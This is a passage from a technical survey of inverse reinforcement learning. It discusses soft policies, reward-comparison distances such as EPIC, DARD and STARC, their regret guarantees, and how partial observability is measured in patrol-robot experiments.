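π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β)

Q and V here include the bonus. Equally good actions are equally likely, as equally good paths are in the 2008 method. In the starting corner of the grid, "right" and "down" each have a probability of one half, whichever action comes first in the software's list. Two learners with the same reward and β therefore always have the same policy, so comparing them no longer depends on tie-breaking.

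This makes the comparison reproducible, but it does not make the learner agree with an expert that always goes right, because the learner gives that expert's first move a probability of only one half. Comparing soft policies is therefore most meaningful when the expert's choices are random in the same way, which an experimenter can arrange in a simulation but cannot assume of a person. Soft policies also complicate ILE because they give every action some probability, including bad ones. Even the soft policy for the true reward therefore loses some value compared with an expert that always chooses the best action.

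The original expectation does hold when behaviour is compared over whole trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour distinguish the difference between the two policies' distributions over trajectories from the difference in their performance under a test reward. If the distributions are close, the performance must be close, but similar performance does not require similar trajectories. In the corridor, 99 of the learner's 100 actions match the expert's but none of its trips do, so comparing whole trips would have revealed the failure.

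### Imitating a patroller or avoiding it

Lost value is still the right measure for imitation, because choosing between learners by LBA could lead us to reject one that loses no value, such as the learner on the five-by-five grid.

A difference in actions that loses no value can still ruin predictions of what the expert will do. Suppose a patroller goes round a ring of 12 squares, arranged like the hours on a clock, and earns 1 each time it moves to a new square. Clockwise and anticlockwise patrols are equally good. The patroller goes clockwise, but the learner happens to return the anticlockwise policy. The ILE and the LBA are both 0. An intruder that relies on the learned policy and last saw the patroller at 12 o'clock expects it to be at 9 o'clock three steps later. If the intruder enters at 3 o'clock to stay far from that square, it meets the patroller there. Its predictions are right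 only every sixth step, when the actual and predicted patrols cross.

The intruder would do better with a soft policy, which gives each direction a probability of one half. The intruder still couldn't predict which way the patroller will go, but would know that both sides of the ring are dangerous. Designers can also remove such ties through their choice of features. In a larger patrol task from the 2019 study, Arora and colleagues rewarded the patroller only for moving between the ends of four hallways in clockwise order, so an anticlockwise patrol would have received no reward. A low ILE there is better evidence of good prediction than it would be on the ring, but only because the features already include the direction of travel.

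LBA measures what an intruder needs better than ILE does, because it penalises predicting the wrong direction around the ring. Weighting it by how often the patroller visits each state would improve it further, since the learner's mistakes do not change where the patroller goes. Ross and colleagues note that when the aim is to predict an expert's actions, the prediction error can serve as the task's cost function.

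An intruder simulates the patrol several steps ahead, so one wrong turn in the simulation puts the simulated patroller in a different hallway from the real one. Scoring whole trajectories is therefore better than scoring separate actions, and the log probability that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes is a natural choice. An intruder could limit the score to the squares and times on its planned route, but the score would then change with every plan.

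## Can a learned reward be compared directly with the true one?

The obvious way to compare a learned reward with the true one is to subtract them entry by entry and measure the size of the difference. In 2011 Choi and Kim used their Tiger problem to show how misleading the result can be. An agent stands in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. It can open either door or listen for the tiger, and what it hears is correct 85 per cent of the time. The table compares the true reward with two others:

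| | True reward | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for listening | −1 | −1 | 3.05 |
| Reward for opening the prize door | 10 | 5.68 | 10 |
| Reward for opening the tiger's door | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Distance from the true reward | 0 | 6.10 | 5.73 |
| True value of the optimal policy | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.02 |

The distance here is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all states and actions. The tiger can be behind either door, so each altered entry occurs twice, and R2's distance is √(2 × 4.05²), or 5.73. R1 is farther away because it nearly halves the prize, but the same policy remains optimal. R2 rewards the agent for listening, so the agent listens for longer than the true reward justifies, and the resulting policy earns little more than half as much.

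*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case. Multiplying any reward separately by a millionth and by minus a millionth produces two rewards that are almost identical as numbers but rank all policies in opposite orders.

R1 is a transformed version of the reward that Choi and Kim's algorithm learned. The algorithm gave listening a reward of 0, and they changed this to −1 with a transformation that preserves the optimal policy. In principle, one could search all such transformations for the version of a learned reward closest to the true one. Choi and Kim considered this hard because there are infinitely many, and compared the values of policies instead.

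### Changes that keep every policy in the same order

In a fixed environment, a reward can change in three ways without altering how it ranks policies. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that any change that preserves this ranking is a combination of these three.

Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, and every policy's value grows or shrinks by that factor.

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

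R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the squares in the three-square corridor have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and the charging station at the end has a potential of 0. The formula uses a reward's value at the moment the robot sets off, so the station's reward of 1, which arrives a step later, enters as 0.9.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| First square to second | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
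| Second square to third | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| Third square to station | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0 − 3 = −2.1 |
| Staying in the first square | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |

Driving to the station is still better than staying put under the shaped reward, even though that reward looks designed to keep the robot away. From the first square, driving there is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 2.1 = −0.271, and staying put for ever is worth −0.1 × 10 = −1. The original values were 0.729 and 0. Both have fallen by exactly 1, the potential of the first square, so the difference is still 0.729. Every policy's value from that square falls by the same amount, because the potential that one move adds on arrival is subtracted by the next move on departure, which leaves only the starting square's potential to subtract.

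Redistribution over next states changes the reward for each outcome of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. Suppose that on a slippery floor the action "right" moves the robot nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it where it was. A reward of 1 for every attempt has the same average as a reward of 10 for slipping and 0 for moving, so every policy has the same value under both. If the floor dries and the robot stops slipping, the second reward is always 0. Unlike scaling and shaping, which leave the best policies unchanged in any environment, redistribution guarantees this only for one set of transition probabilities. It also allows any reward on a transition that cannot occur.

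Requiring two rewards to rank all policies the same way is stricter than requiring them to share the same optimal policies. On the nine squares with an open floor, weights of 1 and −1 gave the same best routes as the true weights of 1 and −0.5, but the true weights rank the muddy route above never moving and the other weights rank it below. A distance that is zero only when the two rankings agree would therefore detect this error on the open floor, where ILE could not.

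### EPIC: standardise first, then correlate

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) tried the search that Choi and Kim had considered difficult. It used PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates along a line towards the origin. The search took 31 hours and gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, because it found only approximate matches. The paper's own method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), gave a distance of less than 0.001 in under two hours.

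EPIC avoids the search by converting each reward to a standard form that shaping cannot affect:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random, and E is the average over those draws. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward for every move out of s by 1. The average reward for leaving s also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The term for s′ cancels the potential of s′, and the last term removes any constant.

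The second step is to draw transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. This correlation does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC omits transition probabilities so that the distance stays meaningful if the environment changes. Its designers illustrated the benefit with two rewards on a three-by-three grid with a cliff. On a dry floor, where every move works, both rewards have the same optimal policy, but on a slippery floor only one makes it worth taking a detour to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, whereas watching a trained policy on the dry floor would suggest that they were the same.

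The main experiment used PointMaze, where a simulated point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Several methods learned a reward from artificial data, and the researchers then trained new policies on each finished reward. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward for three coverage distributions, and the average true return over nine training runs.

| Reward | Random moves | Expert's moves | Mixture | Return |
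|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Preferences between trajectories | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the learned rewards, small distances go with good returns and large ones with bad returns, though four rewards in two clear groups make this an easy test to pass. The two rows for adversarial IRL (AIRL) matter most for IRL. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. Both rewards would have passed an evaluation of the imitating policies, but EPIC placed both far from the true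 reward, and one was even negatively correlated with it.

### DARD: the trouble with teleporting robots

EPIC's formula averages the reward for leaving a state s over all next states, including ones the agent cannot reach from s in a single step. This is harmless for a reward that someone wrote down as a formula, but a learned reward has not been trained on any data about such moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, for which a learned reward is likely to be arbitrarily wrong.

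Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps EPIC's Pearson distance but changes the standard form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

Here a transition model supplies S′ as a possible successor of s, and S″ as a possible successor of s′. DARD therefore needs the transition probabilities or a model that approximates them.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD and EPIC in two simulations, averaging over five repetitions. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. The researchers deliberately made one reward correct on every possible transition and random noise on impossible ones. When the transitions came from random actions, this reward's DARD distance from the true reward was 0 in both tasks, while its EPIC distance was 0.642 in Bouncing Balls and 0.529 in Reacher.

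Learned rewards had the same problem. In Bouncing Balls, a reward learned by regression produced policies at least as good as those from the true reward, yet its EPIC distance was 0.690, close to that of an unrelated reward. Its DARD distance was 0.028. When the researchers trained the same kind of model on randomly paired states, including impossible transitions, the EPIC distance fell to 0.014. This is convincing evidence that the impossible transitions caused the large distance.

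In Reacher, EPIC also ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It placed the one learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned by regression, with distances of 0.165 and 0.182, although the policies trained on them earned returns of 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, but that small gap gives little indication of how much the returns differ.

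When neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as with a smooth reward and short time steps, DARD picks up mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze, where EPIC had performed well. DARD also does not completely avoid impossible transitions, because its last term pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′, and the agent may be unable to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible move but differ on the impossible ones have a DARD distance above zero, even though every policy gets zero reward under both.

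Whether EPIC should count impossible transitions depends on the purpose of the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues accept that, without knowledge of the transitions, one could justifiably call two rewards different even if they differ only on impossible ones, since the environment might change and make those possible. Their objection concerns physical settings where the transitions will stay much the same, and learned rewards whose values on impossible transitions mean little.

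### STARC: removing all three changes

EPIC and DARD remove scaling and shaping but do not fully remove redistribution. Skalse and colleagues set out to remove all three with Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances that share three steps. The first puts the reward in a standard form. The simplest way uses the value function V of any fixed policy, computed under the reward in question:

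C(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average covers the next states that the action can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. This removes redistribution and gives impossible transitions no weight. The other terms remove shaping.

In the corridor, let the fixed policy be the expert's, which always drives to the station. Under the original reward, the third square is worth 0.9, and staying there for one step gets a standardised reward of 0 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.09. Under the shaped reward, the square is worth −2.1 and staying there earns −0.3, so the standardised reward is −0.3 + 2.1 − 0.9 × 2.1, which is also −0.09. Waiting one step beside the station therefore loses 0.09 in value under either reward. When the fixed policy is the expert's, standardised rewards are the losses from the performance-difference identity with a minus sign.

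The second step divides the standardised reward by its size, which removes differences in scale, and the third measures the distance between the two resulting rewards. Researchers can choose the norm for each step. With the L2 norm for both, the distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposites, twice EPIC's range. STARC depends on the transition probabilities, but researchers who do not know them can estimate the averages by sampling transitions.

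Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards using 223 distance measures, and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the regret between the optimal policies. With L2 norms throughout, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Switching STARC to the L1 norm raised its correlation to 0.873.

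STARC's standard form beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms that the researchers tried. However, a bad choice of norm lowered the correlation far more than a less complete standard form did, and one combination cut it to 0.052 for EPIC's form. The test also favoured STARC, because the researchers measured regret in the same environment whose transitions STARC had used, and many transitions in these sparse MDPs were impossible.

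Sampling is a weak point in larger tasks. In a version of Reacher with continuous states, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 instead of 2 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would not guess that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

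### What does a small distance guarantee?

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* includes a proof that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If a robot follows the optimal policy for the learned reward instead of the one for the true reward R, then

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the L2 norm of the true reward. The coverage factor K is the largest ratio between how often either optimal policy makes a transition and how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any transition probabilities that keep K finite, including those of environments no one has tried yet.

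The bound is loose because, with uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For nine squares and five actions, that is 405. With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier on ‖R‖₂D then reaches 64,800, so the distance has to be tiny before the bound rules anything out.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC guarantees neither a low nor a high regret, which seems to contradict this. The two results are compatible because they measure regret against different yardsticks. Skalse and colleagues divide the loss by the range of the true reward, meaning the gap in value between the best policy and the worst. They also consider any switch from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly, and not only a switch between two optimal policies. This matters in practice, since training often stops well short of an optimum.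 They call a distance sound if some constant U exists such that

loss from the switch ≤ U × range × distance

and complete if, for some constant L above zero, every pair of rewards has a switch that loses at least L × range × distance. Every STARC distance is both. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

EPIC can fail to be sound. Suppose two rewards both assign a million to jumping between opposite corners of the nine squares in one move, which the robot cannot do. On every move it can make, the rewards are exact opposites. If the coverage distribution includes all transitions, the shared million dominates the correlation and the EPIC distance is close to zero. But the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other. The 2020 bound still holds because the million also makes ‖R‖₂ enormous, but the bound is then too loose to be useful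 for a robot that can gain or lose only a few units. EPIC is not complete either. The trap reward in Wulfe and colleagues' experiment had a large EPIC distance but produced good policies.

The 2020 paper had already acknowledged that its distance gives no lower bound on regret, and argued that no distance could give one for arbitrary environments. If the environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, and the reward does not depend on the action either, every policy earns the same return and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by fixing one environment. In the random environment just described, it would standardise every such reward to zero and give a distance of 0, but that distance would not show how the rewards compare in any other environment.

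STARC therefore has the better guarantee when the environment is known and will not change, or when the researcher can recompute the distance with the new environment's transitions. Of the two, only EPIC's weaker guarantee extends to an environment whose transitions are not yet known. STARC's theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and they prove that U and L exist but not that they are close together. DARD had the best record on learned rewards in Wulfe and colleagues' own experiments, but they gave no regret bound for it.

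### Accurate on the test data, wrong after optimisation

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model by its error on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is risky for a learned reward, because optimising the reward changes the data distribution. The new policy leads to situations where the learned reward is high, and the test set may contain few examples of them.

A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by ε on average over the test transitions, and no policy of interest makes any transition more than K times as often as the test set does. Then the learned reward misjudges a policy's average earnings by at most Kε per step, and its discounted total by at most Kε/(1 − γ). Two such errors can add up, one for the truly optimal policy and one for the policy that looks optimal, so

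regret ≤ 2Kε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.2 if K is 10 and 200 if K is 10,000. If a policy makes a transition that is not in the test set, K is infinite and there is no limit. The K in the EPIC bound has the same role.

A single error in the learned reward can cause high regret. Suppose a transition makes up one ten-thousandth of the test set. If the learned reward overstates it by 10 and is exact everywhere else, the average error is only 0.001. On the nine squares, an error of 10 is ten times the reward for the charging station, so a planner that maximises the learned reward will plan a route to that transition. Nobody can calculate K for the optimised policy beforehand, because that requires knowing where the policy will go.

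The "Mirage" reward in the PointMaze table is designed to exploit this. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The expert never goes there, so on the expert's transitions Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was as small as the true reward's distance from itself. Policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. The error showed up only when the distance was measured on a mixture of expert and random moves, which often got round the wall and then wandered. On that mixture, the distance was 0.397.

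This is a particular danger in IRL, where demonstrations are often the only data. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* recommends coverage that is broad but limited to plausible transitions. That limit anticipates part of DARD's objection, because as coverage broadens, a larger share of it consists of transitions on which the learned reward was not trained.

### Parameter error and normalised rewards

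Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still list EPIC, DARD and STARC as the distances for comparing rewards. They advise combining these distances with the performance of trained policies and methods that make a reward easier to inspect. Two recent theoretical papers on IRL measure reward recovery differently, by restricting the problem so that there is only one reward to recover.

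Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) measure the error in the weights of a linear reward. They do not use the plain difference, which would run into the same trouble as in the Tiger problem, but

(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ* − θ̂)

where θ̂ holds the learned weights and θ* the weights that unlimited demonstrations would give. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss that the learner minimises. It is large in directions where a small change of weights alters the predicted behaviour a lot, and zero in directions where a change has no effect.

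For the robot that took six shortest routes to the station and crossed the mud on one trip in ten, the station's weight does not affect the choice between those routes, so any error in it counts as zero. For the mud weight, H is the variance of the number of muddy squares per trip, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the learner estimates −2.0 when unlimited data would give −2.9, its error is 0.9² × 0.09, or about 0.07.

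Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when each action has only one possible outcome and the expert follows a soft policy for some reward in the class. They do not test these results experimentally.

This error is close to a measure of behaviour, although it is written in terms of weights. The same theorem shows that, given enough data, it matches the difference between the two policies' trajectory distributions up to constant factors. It therefore ignores exactly those parts of the reward that the training environment leaves undetermined. If crates later block the clean routes, the station's weight determines whether the trip through the mud is worth making, and a parameter error of zero is no evidence that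 the learner has that weight right.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes the undetermined part of the reward in advance. The method assumes that the expert follows a soft policy, and it requires the user to specify an average reward for each state, weighted over the actions in some chosen way. Economists usually do this by giving one action, such as doing nothing, a reward of zero. With these averages fixed, only one reward fits the behaviour, and an experimenter can compare it with the true reward entry by entry, provided the true reward satisfies the same condition.

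Suppose a patroller's last move in a run is left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If turning right has a reward of 0, turning left must have a reward of ln 4, about 1.39. If the two rewards must average zero, they are 0.69 for left and −0.69 for right. Both pairs of rewards describe the same preference, so readers can't interpret a reward error without knowing which condition the experimenter chose.

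In longer tasks, the method first estimates the probability of each action, which is an ordinary classification problem. The logarithms of these probabilities form a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. The method then computes the value function of a reference policy under that reward and uses it to shift the reward so that it meets the chosen condition. When the specified averages are all zero, this shift is the same as STARC's first step, with the reference policy as STARC's fixed policy. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs a single reference action with a known reward.

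A unique reward is not necessarily the true one, because any behaviour that gives every action some probability has a normalised reward of this kind, even if the expert was not maximising a reward with a bonus for randomness. If the user sets the wrong averages, the recovered reward differs from the true one by a shaping term tied to the original environment's transition probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that this difference is harmless for comparing policies under the original transitions and discount factor. The logarithms of the action probabilities are already enough for that. The choice of averages matters when the transitions or discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

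## How is the visible share of the expert's behaviour defined and varied?

The patrol studies score a learner while varying how much of the expert it can see. Researchers often call any incomplete view "partial observability", but the term covers several different problems. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) uses it both for a learner that sees only part of the demonstrations and for an expert that sees only part of the world.

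### What the learner can miss

In the patrol studies, walls and the range of the learner's sensors hide the same states throughout. Arora and colleagues call this occlusion, where the learner sees a state either fully or not at all. One way to handle it, which Bogert and Doshi used in 2014, is to compare the expert's behaviour with the learner's predictions only in the visible states.

That comparison fails when different states are hidden on different trips. Suppose a patroller passes a junction on all ten trips, but the learner's view is blocked on five. A simple count gives half a visit per trip, as if the patroller often avoided the junction. Bogert and colleagues simulated this problem with a drone that tracks a fugitive across a three-by-four grid, where forest covers some of the squares and the cover can differ between trajectories. They could not run two earlier methods when the cover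 changed, because both require the same states to be hidden in every trajectory. Changing occlusion is common in workplaces. Bogert and Doshi (2017) point out in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* that two experts working close together may block each other from view. When Suresh and Doshi filmed a person sorting onions, passers-by blocked the camera and hid an average of four states in each of the 12 trajectories.

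Sometimes the learner sees every state but only part of each action. In the ball-sorting task, the hidden part was the force of the grip. The model had seven actions, including hard and soft versions of both grabbing and releasing, but the recordings could directly distinguish only five because they did not show force. People handled balls more slowly when they were being gentle, so Bogert and colleagues included the duration of the previous action in the state. Counting visible states would rate this learner's view as complete, even though it could not directly see the grip force, which it needed to know to avoid crushing the clay balls.

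Observer noise means that the learner receives readings that may be wrong. In Shahryari and Doshi (2017), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, the learner hides from a patroller and listens to it. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a single reading indicates roughly how far away the patroller is, and rising intensity suggests that it is approaching. Background noise distorts both estimates. A learner usually knows when its view is blocked, but it doesn't know which readings are wrong, so it needs an observation model that gives the probability of each reading for every true state and action.

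Complete noise amounts to occlusion, because a reading that is equally likely whatever the patroller does carries no information. When the view is empty, however, the learner can infer that the patroller is in one of the hidden states.

Recent work has paid more attention to information that the expert used but nobody recorded. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that doctors who choose a treatment by blood pressure will look inconsistent in a dataset that omits it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a driver responds to the braking of the car in front. The data omit the braking, which also affects the distance between the cars, and the policy IRL produces earns only half the expert's expected reward.

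Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate this kind of variable from disturbances that the expert cannot see either. In their example, airline staff know about seasonal demand when they set a profit margin, but not how operating costs will fluctuate. Both affect the recorded ticket price, but neither is in the dataset. A learner should try to infer seasonal demand from earlier prices, because it explains the staff's choices, and filter out the cost fluctuations, which the staff did not choose. A percentage of visible states cannot describe this problem, because the missing variables are not in the learner's model.

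### When the expert has a limited view

A patroller knows where it is, even if the learner does not. Modelling Choi and Kim's experts, which act on beliefs rather than known states, requires a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds three things to an MDP: a set of observations, the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state, and an initial belief. After taking action a and observing z, the expert updates its belief b to

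b′(s′) = O(s′,a,z) Σₛ T(s,a,s′) b(s) / P(z|b,a)

T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and O is the probability of observing z in s′. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the Tiger problem, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is behind the left door. Hearing the tiger on the left once raises the belief to 0.85, and hearing it there again raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

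If a learner wrongly modelled this expert as an MDP, the model would treat the tiger's location as known to the expert. Listening would then carry a penalty of 1 and achieve nothing, so the learner could explain the listening only by inferring a false reward for it.

Choi and Kim's learner received either the expert's whole policy or a record of the expert's actions and observations, from which it could reconstruct the expert's beliefs. The patrol studies have the opposite arrangement, with a well-informed expert and a poorly informed learner. Suresh and Doshi therefore regard methods for POMDP experts as irrelevant to their problem.

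The learner may also have less information than the expert when it performs the task, which Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022) call information asymmetry in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Partial Information*. They point out that even a learner that knew the true reward might behave differently from the expert. An expert that could see which door hid the tiger would open the other one immediately, while a learner with the same reward would have to listen first. The learner's accuracy at matching the expert's actions would be low, and improving the learned reward would not raise it. Djeumou and colleagues partly compensate by giving the learner extra information about the task, written in formal logic, such as a rule against leaving the road on the way to a target.

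In experiments on people, both the expert and the observer can have limited information. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) considers a researcher who can record a person's movements but not what the person perceived, believed or intended. For example, a person who detours through a well-lit area may be trying to see better, or may find that route less effort. The method keeps a probability distribution over the person's belief and estimates their perceptual uncertainty and cost function together.

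### Cells, time steps and visits

For the patrol task, Bogert and Doshi defined the degree of observability as the proportion of (x, y) cells that the learner can see. A state also includes the direction the patroller faces, so each visible cell reveals several states. The 124 states in the 2019 study are 31 cells with four directions each, so at 30 per cent observability the learner sees about nine cells.

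Suresh and Doshi instead varied the share of time steps missing from each trajectory, from 10 to 40 per cent. This share matches the share of hidden cells only if the expert spends as much time in the average visible cell as in the average hidden one. Suppose a patroller spends 90 per cent of its time in a building's ten corridor cells and the rest in its ten side-room cells. A learner that sees only the corridor and a learner that sees only the rooms both have a degree of observability of 50 per cent, but over 1,000 steps the first sees the patroller 900 times and the second 100 times.

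A visit-weighted measure captures this difference:

visit-weighted visibility = Σ d(s), summed over the visible states

Here d(s) is the fraction of time the expert spends in state s. The visible share is 90 per cent for the first learner and 10 per cent for the second. A learner can estimate this share by recording how much of the time the expert is in view, without knowing what happens out of sight.

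Even this measure treats every step as equally informative. For example, a patroller might drive back and forth along a corridor of ten cells, turning round at each end. If every action works, a full cycle takes 18 moves and two turns, and the patroller spends two steps in each cell. The table compares two viewpoints.

| | Learner sees the eight middle cells | Learner sees the two end cells |
|---|---|---|
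| Cells visible | 80% | 20% |
| Time steps visible | 80% | 20% |
| Moves visible per cycle | 16 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Turns visible per cycle | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The learner with the higher visible share on both percentages never sees a turn. If the reward has a feature for turning round at the ends, it is active only in hidden states. Bogert and colleagues explain that a gradient method that ignores hidden steps then has a zero gradient for that feature and cannot learn its weight. A learner that infers the hidden steps could still work out that the patroller turned, because the patroller leaves view heading one way and returns heading the other. The learner watching the two ends sees far less but can easily fill in the straight drive between them.

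These features resemble those in the actual patrol tasks, which reward moving and turning in particular places. It would therefore be useful to report how often each feature is active in view and out of view.

Noise percentages are just as ambiguous. In Suresh and Doshi's fugitive task, a noise level of 30 per cent means a 30 per cent chance that the drone's sensors mistake the goal square for the square at the other end of a hidden tunnel, so the error affects a single location. In their onion task, the noise level is an estimate of how often the vision software misreads the onion or the state of the sorting, which can happen throughout the task.

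### Changing only the visibility

An experimenter who widens the learner's view usually changes several other things too. The most obvious is the amount of data, because

steps observed = steps watched × visit-weighted visibility

In 2014 Bogert and Doshi used the same spread of observation times at every degree of observability. This is a fair test of whether a wider view helps a robot with limited time to watch, but a wider view also gives the robot more observations. Their physical robots took 3.5 seconds per action, so 350 seconds cover 100 actions. If the patroller divides its time evenly between cells, the learner sees 10 of those actions at 10 per cent visibility and all 100 with a full view.

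To observe 300 steps of the expert's behaviour, a learner with 30 per cent visibility would have to watch for 1,000 steps and one with 70 per cent visibility for about 429, so their watching times would differ. No single comparison can hold both watching time and the number of observed steps constant while visibility changes. A thorough study therefore needs one series with equal watching time and another with equal numbers of observed steps.

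Computing time is another confound for methods that reconstruct the hidden steps. With four possible actions, a gap of five steps allows up to 4⁵, or 1,024, sequences of actions, and a gap of ten allows over a million. Methods avoid checking them all, but longer gaps still tend to take more computation. In the 2019 study, the time limit changed with visibility. Letting every learner finish, and reporting its running time separately, would show how much it can infer from each view. An equal time limit would show how well it performs when a robot must act by a deadline.

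The experimenter also has to choose which states to hide. In the ten-cell corridor, hiding every second cell removes half of the time steps in gaps of one or two steps, while hiding the last five cells removes half in a single gap of ten. With only one arrangement at each level of visibility, an apparent effect of visibility may come from the position of a turning point or the length of a gap. Averaging over many arrangements reduces this risk. Another useful control is to remove the same number of time steps at random, which would show how much of the loss comes from missing data and how much from missing particular places.

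In a simulation, the experimenter can apply all these arrangements to the same recorded patrols, so that chance differences in the expert's behaviour do not affect the comparison. Another strength of Suresh and Doshi's fugitive experiment is that it varied occlusion at fixed noise levels of 0 and 30 per cent, and varied noise separately with no occlusion. Bogert and colleagues, by contrast, tested changing occlusion at high and randomly varying levels, so comparing that test with their fixed-occlusion test cannot isolate the effect of changing which states are hidden between trajectories.

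### Why physical robots rarely allow it

In Bogert and Doshi's physical trials, the learner waited in a side room from which it could see about 10 per cent of the cells. It could not easily move to get a better view, because the patrollers would have spotted it immediately and its route to the goal would have changed. The researchers varied the observation time instead of the visible share. Arora and colleagues had the same problem in their hallway trials, where the learner saw less than 30 per cent of the patrols, and varied the number of trajectories.

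Physical trials are also slow. Bogert and Doshi allowed up to 20 minutes per run, so matching the 200 runs behind each point in their simulation of the same hallway would have taken up to 67 hours for one degree of observability. Shahryari and Doshi had to limit runs to 30 minutes because of the robots' batteries, and completed ten runs per method. Their microphone gave the learner noisy information about a patroller it could not see, without exposing the learner, but did not widen the learner's view.

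An experimenter could mount cameras along the hallway and give the learner images from only some of them. This would vary visibility without moving the learner, and the same recordings could be used for every level of visibility. But it would no longer test a robot that has to rely on its own sensors.

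## Does seeing more of the expert improve accuracy and success?

Seeing more of the expert helps a learner if its model can account for what comes into view, but can harm it otherwise. The clearest evidence comes from Bogert and Doshi's 2014 patrol experiment, which compared two learners that differed only in whether they modelled the patrollers' meetings with each other. As its view widened, the learner that modelled these meetings became more accurate. The other gradually became less accurate, and with a full view it did no better than when it could see a tenth of the area.

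### Fitting a reward to the visible states

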